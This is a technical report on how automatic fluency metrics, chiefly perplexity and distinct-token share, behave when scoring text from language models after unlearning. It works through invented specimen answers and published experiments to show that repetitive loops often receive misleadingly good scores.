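# Automatic fluency metrics for text generated after language model unlearning

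## What unlearning can do to a model's text, and what a fluency metric measures

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces specific knowledge. Demand for it comes from privacy law, copyright disputes and concern about dangerous knowledge. Most recent work concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Retraining such a model from scratch without the unwanted material usually costs too much, so researchers train the existing model a little further to try to undo part of what it learned.

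That extra training can damage the model's writing as well as its knowledge. A model that used to answer in sentences may repeat one word (a loop), string real words together without meaning (word salad), or return blank space. Fluency metrics are automatic scores that researchers use to detect this damage. Some count repeated words, some measure how predictable a text is, and some are ratings from a second language model. Different metrics can give the same answer very different scores.

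The forget set holds the examples whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which it should behave as before. The retain model is trained without the forget set, and ideally the unlearned model would behave just like it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define this goal formally. Because training involves chance, a training procedure yields a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning requires the same distribution that training without the forget set would have given, and approximate unlearning allows a gap up to a stated tolerance. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this goal. Much of the literature also uses it for teaching a model to refuse or for suppressing a particular answer, and this report uses the wider sense.

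Whether broken text counts as a failure depends on the goal. A retain model that had never seen a novelist's biography would still write a grammatical sentence about her, so by that standard a repetitive loop is clearly a failure. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, wanted to stop harmful or copyrighted output using only examples of bad answers, and they accepted nonsensical strings as the best result available under that restriction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, acknowledge that gibberish may be tolerable if the goal is only to block undesirable content, but not if the goal is to imitate the retain model.

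### How suppression turns into broken text

Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training lowers a loss, the negative log probability that the model gives to the correct text. GA raises that loss on the forget set, which drives the probability of the forget-set answers towards zero. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so other tokens gain the probability that the target token loses. In a single GA step on the model's raw scores for the next token, the target's score falls by η(1 − p), where p is its probability and η the step size. Every other token's score rises by η times its own probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives this "squeezing effect" and finds that it grows stronger when the target is already improbable. GA does not settle down, because the target's score still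 drops by almost η at each step once p is near zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute what they call catastrophic collapse to these continued large updates. In their runs, the model drifted quickly away from its starting point, its general usefulness fell to zero, and its answers turned to gibberish.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose instead, treats each forget-set answer as a dispreferred response. Its loss is

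(2/β) · E[ log( 1 + (π/π₀)^β ) ]

where π is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, π₀ the probability that the original model gave it, E the average over the forget set and β a positive setting. The loss cannot fall below zero, whereas GA's has no floor. The gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight, 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β), which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes improbable. With β = 1, an answer whose probability has dropped a hundredfold has a weight of about 0.02. With β = 0.1 the weight is still about 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes GA. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that GA moves away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps and NPO only in proportion to its logarithm. That slows the collapse without ruling it out.

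The text a model generates after unlearning depends on which tokens gain the probability that the suppressed tokens lose. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "probability seesaw". When the original model has several plausible next tokens, suppressing the first makes the second more likely, and the second may reveal the same information in other words. Continued suppression then lowers the second token's probability too, and the probability spreads over random tokens. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of the earlier stage in a model unlearned with NPO. The original model had answered that a fictitious author writes her books in English to reach a global audience, and the unlearned model answered, "She mainly writes in English."

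The later stage is less clear. The squeezing effect predicts that probability will concentrate on one token, which would fit repetitive text, whereas Xu and colleagues describe a spread over random tokens, which would fit word salad. Yet their own GA sample from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, is the word "at" repeated 128 times. Both descriptions could be right at different positions in an answer. The first word could be nearly arbitrary, and repetition could then sustain itself because each new token depends on those before it.

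The problem is not confined to GA and NPO. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction, rather than changing the output probabilities directly. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in each token and so produces wrong or nonsensical answers.

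### Why forgetting scores miss the damage

Most forgetting scores measure whether the model still produces the reference answer. A blank or looping answer doesn't contain the fact the model was meant to forget, so it gets a perfect score.

Li and colleagues show this with one GA model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model repeated "always" for its entire reply. It scored 0.00, the best possible value, on three standard metrics: the probability of the reference answer, the overlap in wording with that answer, and a ratio that compares the probability of the right answer with that of wrong ones.

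Scores based on facts rather than wording have the same gap. The Knowledge Forgetting Rate of Xu and colleagues counts an answer as forgotten if it covers fewer than 30 per cent of the key entities in the reference answer, or if it contradicts that answer. A loop of repeated text names no entities, so it counts as forgotten. On KnowUnDo, a dataset of simulated private information, one GA variant reached a forgetting rate of 1.00, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model used as a judge, rated the fluency of its answers 1.01 on a scale from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues' own method had a lower forgetting rate, 0.88, and a fluency of 4.94, so ranking the two by forgetting rate alone would favour the model with unreadable answers.

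*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) searched unlearned models' answers to 400 forget-set questions for refusal phrases and found none under any configuration. The models produced degenerate text instead, and the configuration with the best unlearning score did not produce the most coherent text.

Some forgetting scores can register collapse. TOFU's own measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retain model. It takes each model's ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability on many questions and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. A high p-value means that the two models are hard to tell apart. When Zhang and colleagues ran GA on the task of forgetting 1 per cent of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell steeply as the model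 collapsed. However, the measure requires training a retain model. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers use TOFU without this comparison and only check that the answer is gone. Forget quality is also based on the probabilities of prepared answers, so a low value does not show whether the model's actual replies are loops, word salad or fluent sentences with an odd pattern of probabilities.

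Some papers therefore score text quality separately. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds a repetition measure to flag degenerate output that task scores would not reveal, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) measures token variety to catch long, repetitive continuations. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses a language model to compare pairs of outputs directly, because accuracy seemed too coarse a measure of grammar and coherence.

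### Perplexity and distinct-token share

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each token of a text. For an answer y of N tokens to a question x,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over the tokens and each probability depends on the question and on everything already written. If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every token has probability 0.1, it is 10. The minimum is 1, which a text reaches only when the model was certain of every token in advance. Lower values therefore mean more predictable text, and researchers take predictable text to be fluent text.

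Low perplexity does not guarantee fluent text, because perplexity averages over tokens and a few bad ones may barely raise it. Suppose that nineteen tokens of an answer have probability 0.99 and the twentieth, an absurd word, has probability 0.001. The perplexity is only about 1.43. Xu and colleagues likewise object that a run of highly probable tokens can hide poor text. Their example of text that loops on "at" has a perplexity of 1.30.

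Papers attach the words "perplexity" or "fluency" to several different quantities, which differ in whose text goes in and which model does the scoring.

*Reference perplexity* is the perplexity of the unlearned model's answers as computed by another model. Yao and colleagues use it as their fluency score, and in their experiments on harmful answers they compute it with the original model, before unlearning. An undamaged model should assign low probability to damaged text, so the text's perplexity should be high, and very high for word salad.

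An evaluator can also let the unlearned model score its own answers. This *self-scored perplexity* measures confidence more than quality, because the model generated the tokens from the same probabilities used to score them. A collapsed model that puts probability 0.99 on "at" at every position would give its own string of repeated "at"s a perplexity of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which is almost the best possible. Papers do not always make clear which version they report. Xu and colleagues describe perplexity as the model's confidence in generating text, which suggests self-scoring but does not name the scoring model.

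*Corpus perplexity* is the unlearned model's perplexity on existing human-written text, such as encyclopaedia articles. A rise means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary language, which is evidence of general damage. The metric does not use the model's own answers, so a model could keep a good corpus perplexity and still loop whenever a question concerns the forget set.

Perplexity also serves as a forgetting score, and a higher value is then better on forget-set answers. Li and colleagues list it among the common measures of how likely a model is to generate the target answers. GA's loss on an answer, divided by the answer's length, is the logarithm of this perplexity, so GA raises it directly. Even on these answers, perplexity is a poor guide to what the model will write. Yao and colleagues ran GA on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 training batches, the loss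 on harmful examples had risen to about 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches the harmful answers had stopped, and the replies in their examples consisted of whitespace.

Distinct-token share is the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number of tokens, so computing it needs no model. Yao and colleagues call it diversity, as do some later papers. A text with no repetition has a share of 1, and one token repeated N times has a share of 1/N. The share depends on length as well as quality, since any long passage of good English repeats "the" and "of", so it is safest to compare answers of similar length. Neither formula has a value for an empty answer, so an evaluator has to decide separately how to count those.

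### Five specimen answers

Five short, invented answers to the question "Where was the novelist Mara Velin born?" show how these scores behave. Velin is also invented, and the true answer, which the model should have forgotten, is Tartu. For simplicity, each word counts as one token and punctuation does not count.

The table gives each answer's distinct-token share and, for contrast, its ROUGE-L recall, a typical forgetting score. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, divided by the length of the reference. The reference here is "Mara Velin was born in Tartu", and lower recall counts as better forgetting.

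| Specimen | Text | Distinct-token share | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | "at" written 20 times | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| FALSE | Mara Velin was born in Lisbon, where her father kept a small bakery beside the river until they moved north. | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| SALAD | river the Lisbon until kept was north bakery her Velin a they beside born father small in where moved Mara | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| LEAK | Mara Velin was born in Tartu, where her father kept a small bakery beside the river until they moved north. | 1.0 | 1.00 |
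| REFUSAL | I do not know where she was born. | 1.0 | 0.33 |

LOOP has the best forgetting score of the five answers. Neither SALAD nor FALSE mentions Tartu, but SALAD scores better only because the shuffling broke up the phrase "Mara Velin was born in".

LOOP and SALAD should score badly on a good fluency metric, and a metric that detects only one of them misses a common kind of damage. FALSE should score well because it is a clear English sentence, though untrue. Whether an untrue answer is a failure of unlearning is a question about content. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) makes the same distinction when it instructs a language model judge to rate whether an answer is readable and coherent and to disregard whether it is correct.

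LEAK and FALSE should score the same, or very nearly, because they differ by only one place name. A large gap would mean that the metric was measuring something other than fluency. Even a good fluency metric therefore cannot show that unlearning worked, because LEAK should pass despite being a complete failure to forget. REFUSAL should also pass, and its length of only eight words should not lower its score.

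Distinct-token share gets LOOP right but SALAD wrong. Changing the threshold won't help, because the formula doesn't depend on word order and SALAD contains exactly the same words as FALSE. Any score based only on word counts has the same limitation.

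## Perplexity under a reference model: the ByteDance experiments of 2023

Reference perplexity can separate FALSE from SALAD, which distinct-token share cannot, because an undamaged model gives low probability to most words of a jumbled sentence. Yao and colleagues at ByteDance Research reported the two scores side by side in 2023, in one of the first studies of unlearning in large language models. Their appendix includes dozens of sample answers, so readers can compare the average scores with the text.

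The ByteDance experiments had three unlearning tasks: to stop giving harmful answers to harmful questions, to stop reproducing the first Harry Potter novel, and to stop giving false answers to misleading questions. Each task used OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, two small open models from Meta, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores reflect early practice and don't show how current models write after unlearning.

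For the harmfulness task, Yao and colleagues drew 200 prompts from the questions used in unlearning, 200 from similar unseen questions and 200 from ordinary ones. They tested GA with an added loss that kept answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's. A second version, GA+Mismatch, also trained the model to answer harmful questions with random replies to unrelated questions. The original model served as the reference model.

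### The "not meaningful" rule

Yao and colleagues noticed that their unlearned models often repeated a single character. A long repetition is easy to predict once it has begun, so its perplexity can be very low, and they judged that fluency "has no meaning" for such text. When more than 80 per cent of the generated text repeated one character, they printed "NM" ("not meaningful") instead of a number.

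In the copyright task, which used 100 prompts per set, GA and GA+Mismatch both left a distinct-token share of 0.007 on all three models, the same share as one token repeated about 140 times. All twelve fluency cells for the unlearned models are marked NM. The models leaked the novel at a rate of 0 or 1 per cent, compared with as much as 81 per cent before unlearning, so unlearning would seem almost completely successful if judged by leak rate alone.

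The hallucination task gave similar results, with shares between 0.001 and 0.132 and NM in every cell. Across the three tasks, 32 of the 36 fluency cells for GA and GA+Mismatch contain no number. Readers can tell from NM that the text has collapsed, but they cannot use it to rank two collapsed models. The cutoff is also abrupt, since the score disappears at 81 per cent repetition, while at 79 per cent the repetition stays in the average and improves it.

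The rule's wording also doesn't match how it was applied. In the printed copyright samples, OPT-1.3B after GA repeats the word "Harry". The most common letter in that word, "r", makes up only 40 per cent of it, so no character comes near 80 per cent. The cell is still marked NM, which suggests that Yao and colleagues also applied the rule to repeated words or tokens. The difference matters for LOOP, the specimen that repeats "at". Half its letters are "a" and half are "t", so a rule about tokens would flag it but a rule about characters would not.

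### Two rows that kept their numbers

The rule did not apply to four fluency cells, all in the harmfulness task. They belong to two combinations of model and method, shown here with the neighbouring cells for the questions used in unlearning.

| Model and method | Harmful answers | Distinct-token share | Fluency as printed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 47% | 0.787 | 2.655 |
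| OPT-1.3B, GA | 1% | 0.118 | NM |
| OPT-1.3B, GA+Mismatch | 6% | 0.832 | 1.509 |
| Llama 2, original | 54% | 0.355 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2, GA | 2% | 0.953 | 1.288 |
| Llama 2, GA+Mismatch | 1% | 0.240 | NM |

OPT-1.3B scored better on diversity and fluency after GA+Mismatch than before, but its sample answers are not more varied or more fluent. Of the fourteen answers to harmful questions that the appendix prints for this model, ten are blank, two consist of one word ("I" or "You"), and two are sentences unrelated to the question. Asked about stealing money, the model replied, "There isn't anything in the universe as massive as the solar system."

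It is unclear how such answers could average a share of 0.832. If each blank had a share near zero, the average for these fourteen could not exceed about 4/14, or 0.29. The blanks may have been very short. A lone newline is one distinct token out of one, so its share is 1, whereas a long run of newlines has a share near zero. The plain GA row fits this explanation, since thirteen of its fourteen printed answers are blank or whitespace and its share is only 0.118. The printed answers may also be unrepresentative of the full 200.

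Blank answers could also explain the fluency score. Suppose a blank answer scores 0.1 on the table's scale and an intact answer 2.655, like the original model's. If 45 per cent of the answers are blank, the average is about 1.51, almost exactly the figure in the table. A model could therefore leave nearly half its answers blank and appear more fluent than it was before unlearning.

Yao and colleagues also trained OPT-1.3B to reply "I can't assist it." to harmful questions. This version had a distinct-token share of 0.864 and a fluency of 1.418, and they found no significant difference in the metrics between it and the other versions. A short refusal is readable, yet its scores are close to those of a model whose printed answers are mostly blank.

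The Llama 2 samples are harder to interpret. After GA, twelve of the fourteen printed answers to harmful questions contain the letters "textt" repeated without spaces. This may be a typesetting accident, because "texttt" is a command in LaTeX, the software researchers usually use to write papers. The raw answers may have contained something else. If the text is genuine, it could explain the high share. A program that splits text at spaces would count the whole run as one word and give it a share of 1. The letter "t" makes up only 60 per cent of the run, so a rule about single characters would not apply either.

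Llama 2's original share of 0.355 is also a poor baseline. The original model often continued past its answer and wrote new questions, and one of its printed answers repeats the same insult throughout a numbered list. The rise to 0.953 after GA is therefore weak evidence that the writing improved.

Reference perplexity did detect one kind of damage, nearly incoherent text, as it should. As a baseline, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a collection of novels without any unlearning loss. OPT-2.7B then answered harmful questions with barely connected scraps of dialogue, and its fluency score worsened from 2.720 to 3.799.

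### Perplexities or logarithms

Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, but six values in the fluency columns are below 1, including the 0.799 for the original Llama 2. Yao and colleagues call the score perplexity throughout. The most likely explanation is that the columns hold the natural logarithm of perplexity.

If the reported values are natural logarithms, the original Llama 2 had a perplexity of about 2.2 and the GA version about 3.6, while OPT-1.3B's perplexity fell from about 14.2 to 4.5 with GA+Mismatch. If they were base-10 logarithms, the original OPT-1.3B would have a perplexity of about 450, which is implausibly high for a model scoring its own answers.

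Taking logarithms does not change which of two texts has the lower perplexity, but it makes the gap look smaller. The printed scores of 2.655 and 1.509 differ by less than a factor of two, while the perplexities differ by more than a factor of three. Taking logarithms also changes averages over many answers, because one very high perplexity then affects the average far less. Labeling the scores as logarithms prevents confusion. For example, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) states that its ratios of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before are reported as base-10 logarithms.

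### A substitute value for blank text

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *WPN* and replaced the misleading scores with a number. Their unlearning method trains a model to move its answers towards harmless examples and away from harmful ones. They compared it with GA on OPT and GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and averaged perplexity over 1,500 responses for each.

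The ByteDance experiments used BERT as the scoring model. Unlike the other models discussed here, BERT predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, so its scores cannot follow the usual left-to-right formula. The common substitute is to hide each word in turn and take the probability BERT gives it. This does not solve the problem of repetition, because BERT can easily predict a hidden word in looping text from the words on either side.

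Chen and colleagues found that repeated whitespace or newlines had a perplexity very close to 1, and set the value for such responses to 500. Invented words had the opposite problem, and their perplexity could reach tens of millions. A single response at ten million would add more than 6,000 to the average of 1,500 responses, so they limited all values to between 1.2 and 1,000. With these changes, the original models had the lowest perplexity, mostly below 10. The new method came second, and GA was much worse.

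The substitute value strongly affects that comparison. Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's responses are whitespace and the rest have a perplexity of 10. Without the replacement, the average is about 4.7, better than if every response were intact. Replacing each whitespace response with 500 gives 304, and replacing it with 50 would give 34. Any large substitute ranks the damaged model correctly, but the size of the gap then depends as much on the substitute as on the text. Chen and colleagues give no reason for choosing 500, a value that makes a blank response count as half as bad as the worst gibberish.

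The substitute improves on the NM rule by giving every model a score, but it covers fewer cases because it applies only to whitespace and newlines. A model that repeated "Harry" would keep its low perplexity, and the lower limit of 1.2 would still be the best possible score.

Both repairs could miss loops of whole phrases. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer that an unlearned model gave to an adversarial prompt. The answer contains "The following is a list of deprecated messages" three times in a row, but no single character or word dominates it, and it is not whitespace.

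### Reverse perplexity

Gandikota and colleagues tested Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method that lowers the probability of text that the model itself would classify as expert knowledge of a chosen subject. They wanted the models to keep writing fluently when asked about that subject after the erasure. To measure fluency, they gave each model questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and let it write up to 500 tokens. They then computed the perplexity of the answers under a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B.

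They call the result reverse perplexity, but it is reference perplexity with an outside model as the scorer. They used an outside model because a model's perplexity on its own text may be biased. The comparison included RMU and RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text.

| Model | Original | RMU | RepNoise | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 10.9 |
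| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 29.9 | 26.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.2 | – | – | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 | – | – | 4.8 |

On Zephyr and Mistral, the scores support the claim that ELM damages fluency less than RMU or RepNoise. On Llama 3 8B, all three methods appear to improve the original model's writing. Yet RMU lowered that model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.1 to 40.1 per cent, and its score on MT-Bench, a rated test of conversation, from 5.6 to 3.9. Given losses of that size, the fall in reverse perplexity of more than half is weak evidence that the text improved. Repetition or other changes in style could produce the same pattern.

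An experiment on Zephyr gives a more direct reason for doubt. Gandikota and colleagues replaced parts of ELM's training signal with random material and printed one answer from each version. When they randomised both the erasing and the fluency parts, the answer was the counting loop "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor" and so on. This version's reverse perplexity was 9.54, better than the complete method's 11.0. When they randomised only the fluency part, the answer was a grammatical but irrelevant refusal to discuss abortion, and the score was the worst of the three, at 13.1. The scores are averages over many answers, so one sample cannot explain them, but their order is the reverse of what the samples would suggest. Neither of the earlier repairs would catch the counting loop either, because the number changes at every step.

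### How the choice of scoring model changes the result

When the original model is the reference, it scores its own answers, which puts any model that writes in a different style at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues also trained OPT-1.3B with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make answers more helpful and less harmful. The resulting model's fluency score was 3.414, against 2.655 for the original. If these scores are logarithms, the perplexities were about 30 and 14. The higher score shows that the answers had become less typical of the original model, but not necessarily less fluent. The GA+Mismatch model's score of 1.509 is also more suspicious, because it is lower, and so better, than the original's on a test that favours the original.

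The original model has also learned the facts that unlearning should remove. LEAK and FALSE, the two twenty-word specimens, differ only in the novelist's birthplace. If the original model gives "Tartu" a probability of 0.9, "Lisbon" 0.001, and every other word the same probability in both specimens, then the perplexity of FALSE is (0.9/0.001)^(1/20), or about 1.4, times that of LEAK. An outside model that was not trained on any text about Mara Velin would have little basis for giving either city a higher probability.

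The following table extends this illustration to all five specimens. The outside model's probabilities are invented. Each word in LEAK, FALSE and REFUSAL has a probability of 0.2, except the city, which has a probability of 0.01. Each word in SALAD has a probability of 0.001. For LOOP, the first "at" has a probability of 0.001, the second 0.05 and each later one 0.9.

| Specimen | Perplexity, original model as reference | Perplexity, outside model as reference |
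|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| LEAK | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| REFUSAL | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| FALSE | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| SALAD | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An outside reference removes the unfair gap between LEAK and FALSE. Like the original model, it detects SALAD but misses LOOP, which has the best score in both columns. The advantage of an outside model also depends on the subject. A general model's training data contains nothing about invented authors but may contain a good deal of biology, so the model could assign a correct answer to a WMDP question a lower perplexity than a fluent wrong one.

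Self-scoring makes the problem with loops worse, because the damage affects the scoring model as well as the text. *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a GA model that repeats "the" and puts a probability of 0.93 on a single token. If every token in its loop had that probability, the loop's self-scored perplexity would be about 1.08. When a sentence has several good endings, a healthy model spreads its probability among them, so it has a higher perplexity on its own text.

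Cong and colleagues' results look at first like a case of self-scoring. GA had the lowest forget-set perplexity of any method on both TOFU (2.84, against 17.00 for the model before unlearning) and KnowUnDo (1.60). But its answers were rated 1.03 and 1.15 for fluency on the two datasets, while the original models scored close to 5. Cong and colleagues take their metrics from *ReLearn*, whose description of perplexity also suggests self-scoring.

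Other values in the same results make it unlikely that the unlearned models simply scored their own answers. A model that always chooses its most probable token gives that token a probability of at least 1/V, where V is its vocabulary size. Llama 2, the main model in these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its perplexity on answers generated this way could not exceed 32,000. Random sampling can push perplexity above that limit, but rarely by much over a whole answer. Yet NPO has a forget-set perplexity of at least ten million on TOFU, and two other methods are near or above one hundred million. Either a different model scored the answers, or the unlearned model scored them under different conditions from those in which it generated them, for example without the question.

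A few extreme answers may dominate these averages, whichever model did the scoring. On TOFU's retain set, NPO had a perplexity of at least one hundred million but a fluency rating of 3.80, which would be hard to reach if most of the answers were gibberish. If the figure is a plain average over the 200 test answers, a single answer with a perplexity of twenty billion could produce it. Capping perplexity, as Chen and colleagues do, or averaging its logarithm would limit the effect of such an outlier, but neither change would raise the low perplexity of an answer that repeats itself in a loop.

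## Why repeated text gets low perplexity: controlled tests

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and it learns to copy. A phrase that has already occurred in the text is easier to predict the next time. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the text "I love oranges . I love oranges ." When the model predicts the second "oranges", it has already seen which word followed "I love".

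Researchers measured how repetition affects token probabilities using a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, made another 1,000 from random tokens, and fed the model each sentence 100 times in a row. By the second occurrence, over 90 per cent of tokens were more probable than in the first, even in the random sentences. The probabilities kept rising with further repetition before levelling off. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable at the start.

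Repetition in the training text is unlikely to explain why repeated text gets low perplexity, because consecutive repeated sentences make up only about 0.02 per cent of the Wikipedia articles used for training. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learns copying as a shortcut, which is often useful because names and set phrases recur within a document. An undamaged reference model therefore has the same tendency to predict repetition, so using one to score the text doesn't prevent repeated text from getting low perplexity.

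Larger models behave similarly. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions made a sentence much more probable in every language model tested.

### How the average hides the first surprise

Perplexity depends on the average negative log probability per token, so a long run of predictable tokens soon outweighs a surprising start. Suppose a reference model gives the first "at" in LOOP a probability of 0.01 and each of the next 19 a probability of 0.95. The negative log probabilities are about 4.6 for the first token and 0.05 for each of the others, or about 5.6 in total. Dividing by 20 gives an average of 0.28, and exponentiating that gives a perplexity of about 1.3.

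A well-formed sentence of twenty words might have ten words, such as "the" and "of", with a probability of 0.4 each, and ten less predictable words with a probability of 0.025 each. Its perplexity would be 10. For LOOP to have a perplexity that high, its first "at" would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

The loop's perplexity also falls as the loop gets longer. With the same probabilities, five "at"s have a perplexity of 2.6, ten have 1.7 and a hundred have 1.1. Adding the 20-word loop to the end of the sound sentence lowers the sentence's perplexity from 10 to 3.6. An added token lowers a text's perplexity whenever the token's probability is greater than 1 divided by the perplexity so far. If the perplexity is 10, any token with a probability above 0.1 lowers it.

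Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result about averaging, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a transformer, the standard type of language model, can confidently copy one string at every length, then at long enough lengths it will copy some other string wrongly with almost the same perplexity. The proof covers most current designs. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on one string of zeros and another that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, while the model became less and less likely to produce the final 1. The results were noisy because the model sometimes tried to stop early. This experiment concerns accuracy, but averaging hides a loop's improbable first word in the same way.

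### Repetition added to good text

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested how a repetitive ending affects the perplexity of good text. They took 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles, averaging 87 tokens, and repeated the last one, five or ten tokens of each up to twelve times. They then scored the passages with GPT2-large. If perplexity measured quality, it should have risen with the repetition.

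| Tokens repeated | Added copies | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412.0 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235.4 | 70% |
| Last 1 | 12 | 34.9 | 0.4% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50.2 | 39% |
| Last 5 | 12 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

Mean perplexity fell in every case. With twelve copies of the last five or ten tokens, every damaged text had lower perplexity than its original. Wang and colleagues also repeated whole texts two, three and four times, and perplexity again fell markedly.

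Adding one extra copy of the last token cut the mean perplexity by almost half, even though 70 per cent of the texts got worse scores. Very short texts probably account for this, because their perplexity can fall so far that a few of them outweigh many small rises in longer texts. For example, a three-token text with a perplexity of 50,000 drops to about 7,000 if a fourth token has a probability of 0.05, while an 87-token text with a perplexity of 30 rises only to 30.4 if the extra token has a probability of 0.01.

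Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity even without repetition, so some of the drop in the table may come from added length. In one example, two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 together. However, Wang and colleagues found that perplexity is fairly stable beyond about 100 tokens.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, used texts above that length, so short length is less likely to explain their result. They took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of around 256 tokens and appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of each paragraph's last four words. They scored the results with GPT2-large and with RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, and measured how many of the four-word sequences in each text were repeats.

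| Copies added | GPT2-large perplexity | RoBERTa-based perplexity | Share of repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8 | 2.64 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 2.24 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 10.7 | 2.02 | 0.287 |
| 30 | 8.1 | 1.87 | 0.378 |

Both kinds of perplexity fell at every step, so the scores improved as the text got worse. In one paragraph that ended "hard to miss.", the first added copy of the ending was only slightly more probable than the original, and later copies became steadily more probable.

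BARTScore, a metric for translations and summaries, failed the same test. It is the average log probability that the BART model gives to one text given another, such as a summary given the original article. Values closer to zero are better. He and colleagues tried ten combinations of variant and task. Eight scored the text with ten added copies higher than the undamaged text, and nine scored the text with thirty higher. One summary variant's score improved from −2.72 to −1.45. The tenth combination scored the text with thirty copies lower, but only by 0.003. BLEURT, a metric trained to compare translations with a reference translation, correctly scored the damaged text lower, but its score rose from 0.666 to 0.689 as the number of copies increased from ten to thirty.

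Another test by He et al. shows that perplexity can also miss some kinds of word salad. They built nonsense texts by joining common four-word sequences at random, such as "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". Real paragraphs had a GPT2-large perplexity of 25.6, while nonsense made from the ten most common sequences scored 4.5 and nonsense made from the hundred most common scored 18.2. Each sequence is easy to predict once it has begun, which offsets the unpredictable jumps between sequences. SALAD would have a much higher perplexity because its shuffled words rarely form familiar phrases.

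He et al. advise researchers to report a diversity measure alongside perplexity, such as n-gram entropy or the share of repeated four-word sequences. The latter did detect the damage in their repetition test.

### Loops that models generated themselves

Copying a phrase onto the end of an encyclopaedia paragraph is artificial damage. Experiments on steering, which changes a model's internal activations to push its output towards a topic, provide more natural examples of repetition because the models generate it themselves.

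In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models towards topics such as yoga and coffee and had them continue open-ended prompts. They used Llama 3.1 8B, the same model Gandikota and colleagues used for reverse perplexity, to rate the outputs' coherence and compute their perplexity. At high steering strengths, every method produced repetition, such as "in the midst of the forest" over and over. Perplexity did not track coherence, and Bhalla and colleagues set the perplexity results aside as not particularly meaningful. They suspected that repetitive outputs were getting low perplexities but did not test this separately.

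The coherence ratings may also explain part of the mismatch. They agreed well with human ratings overall, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.94 depending on the steered model. But the judge gave a coherence score of 5 both to an output that ended in "initially" eight times in a row and to a readable passage about practising yoga.

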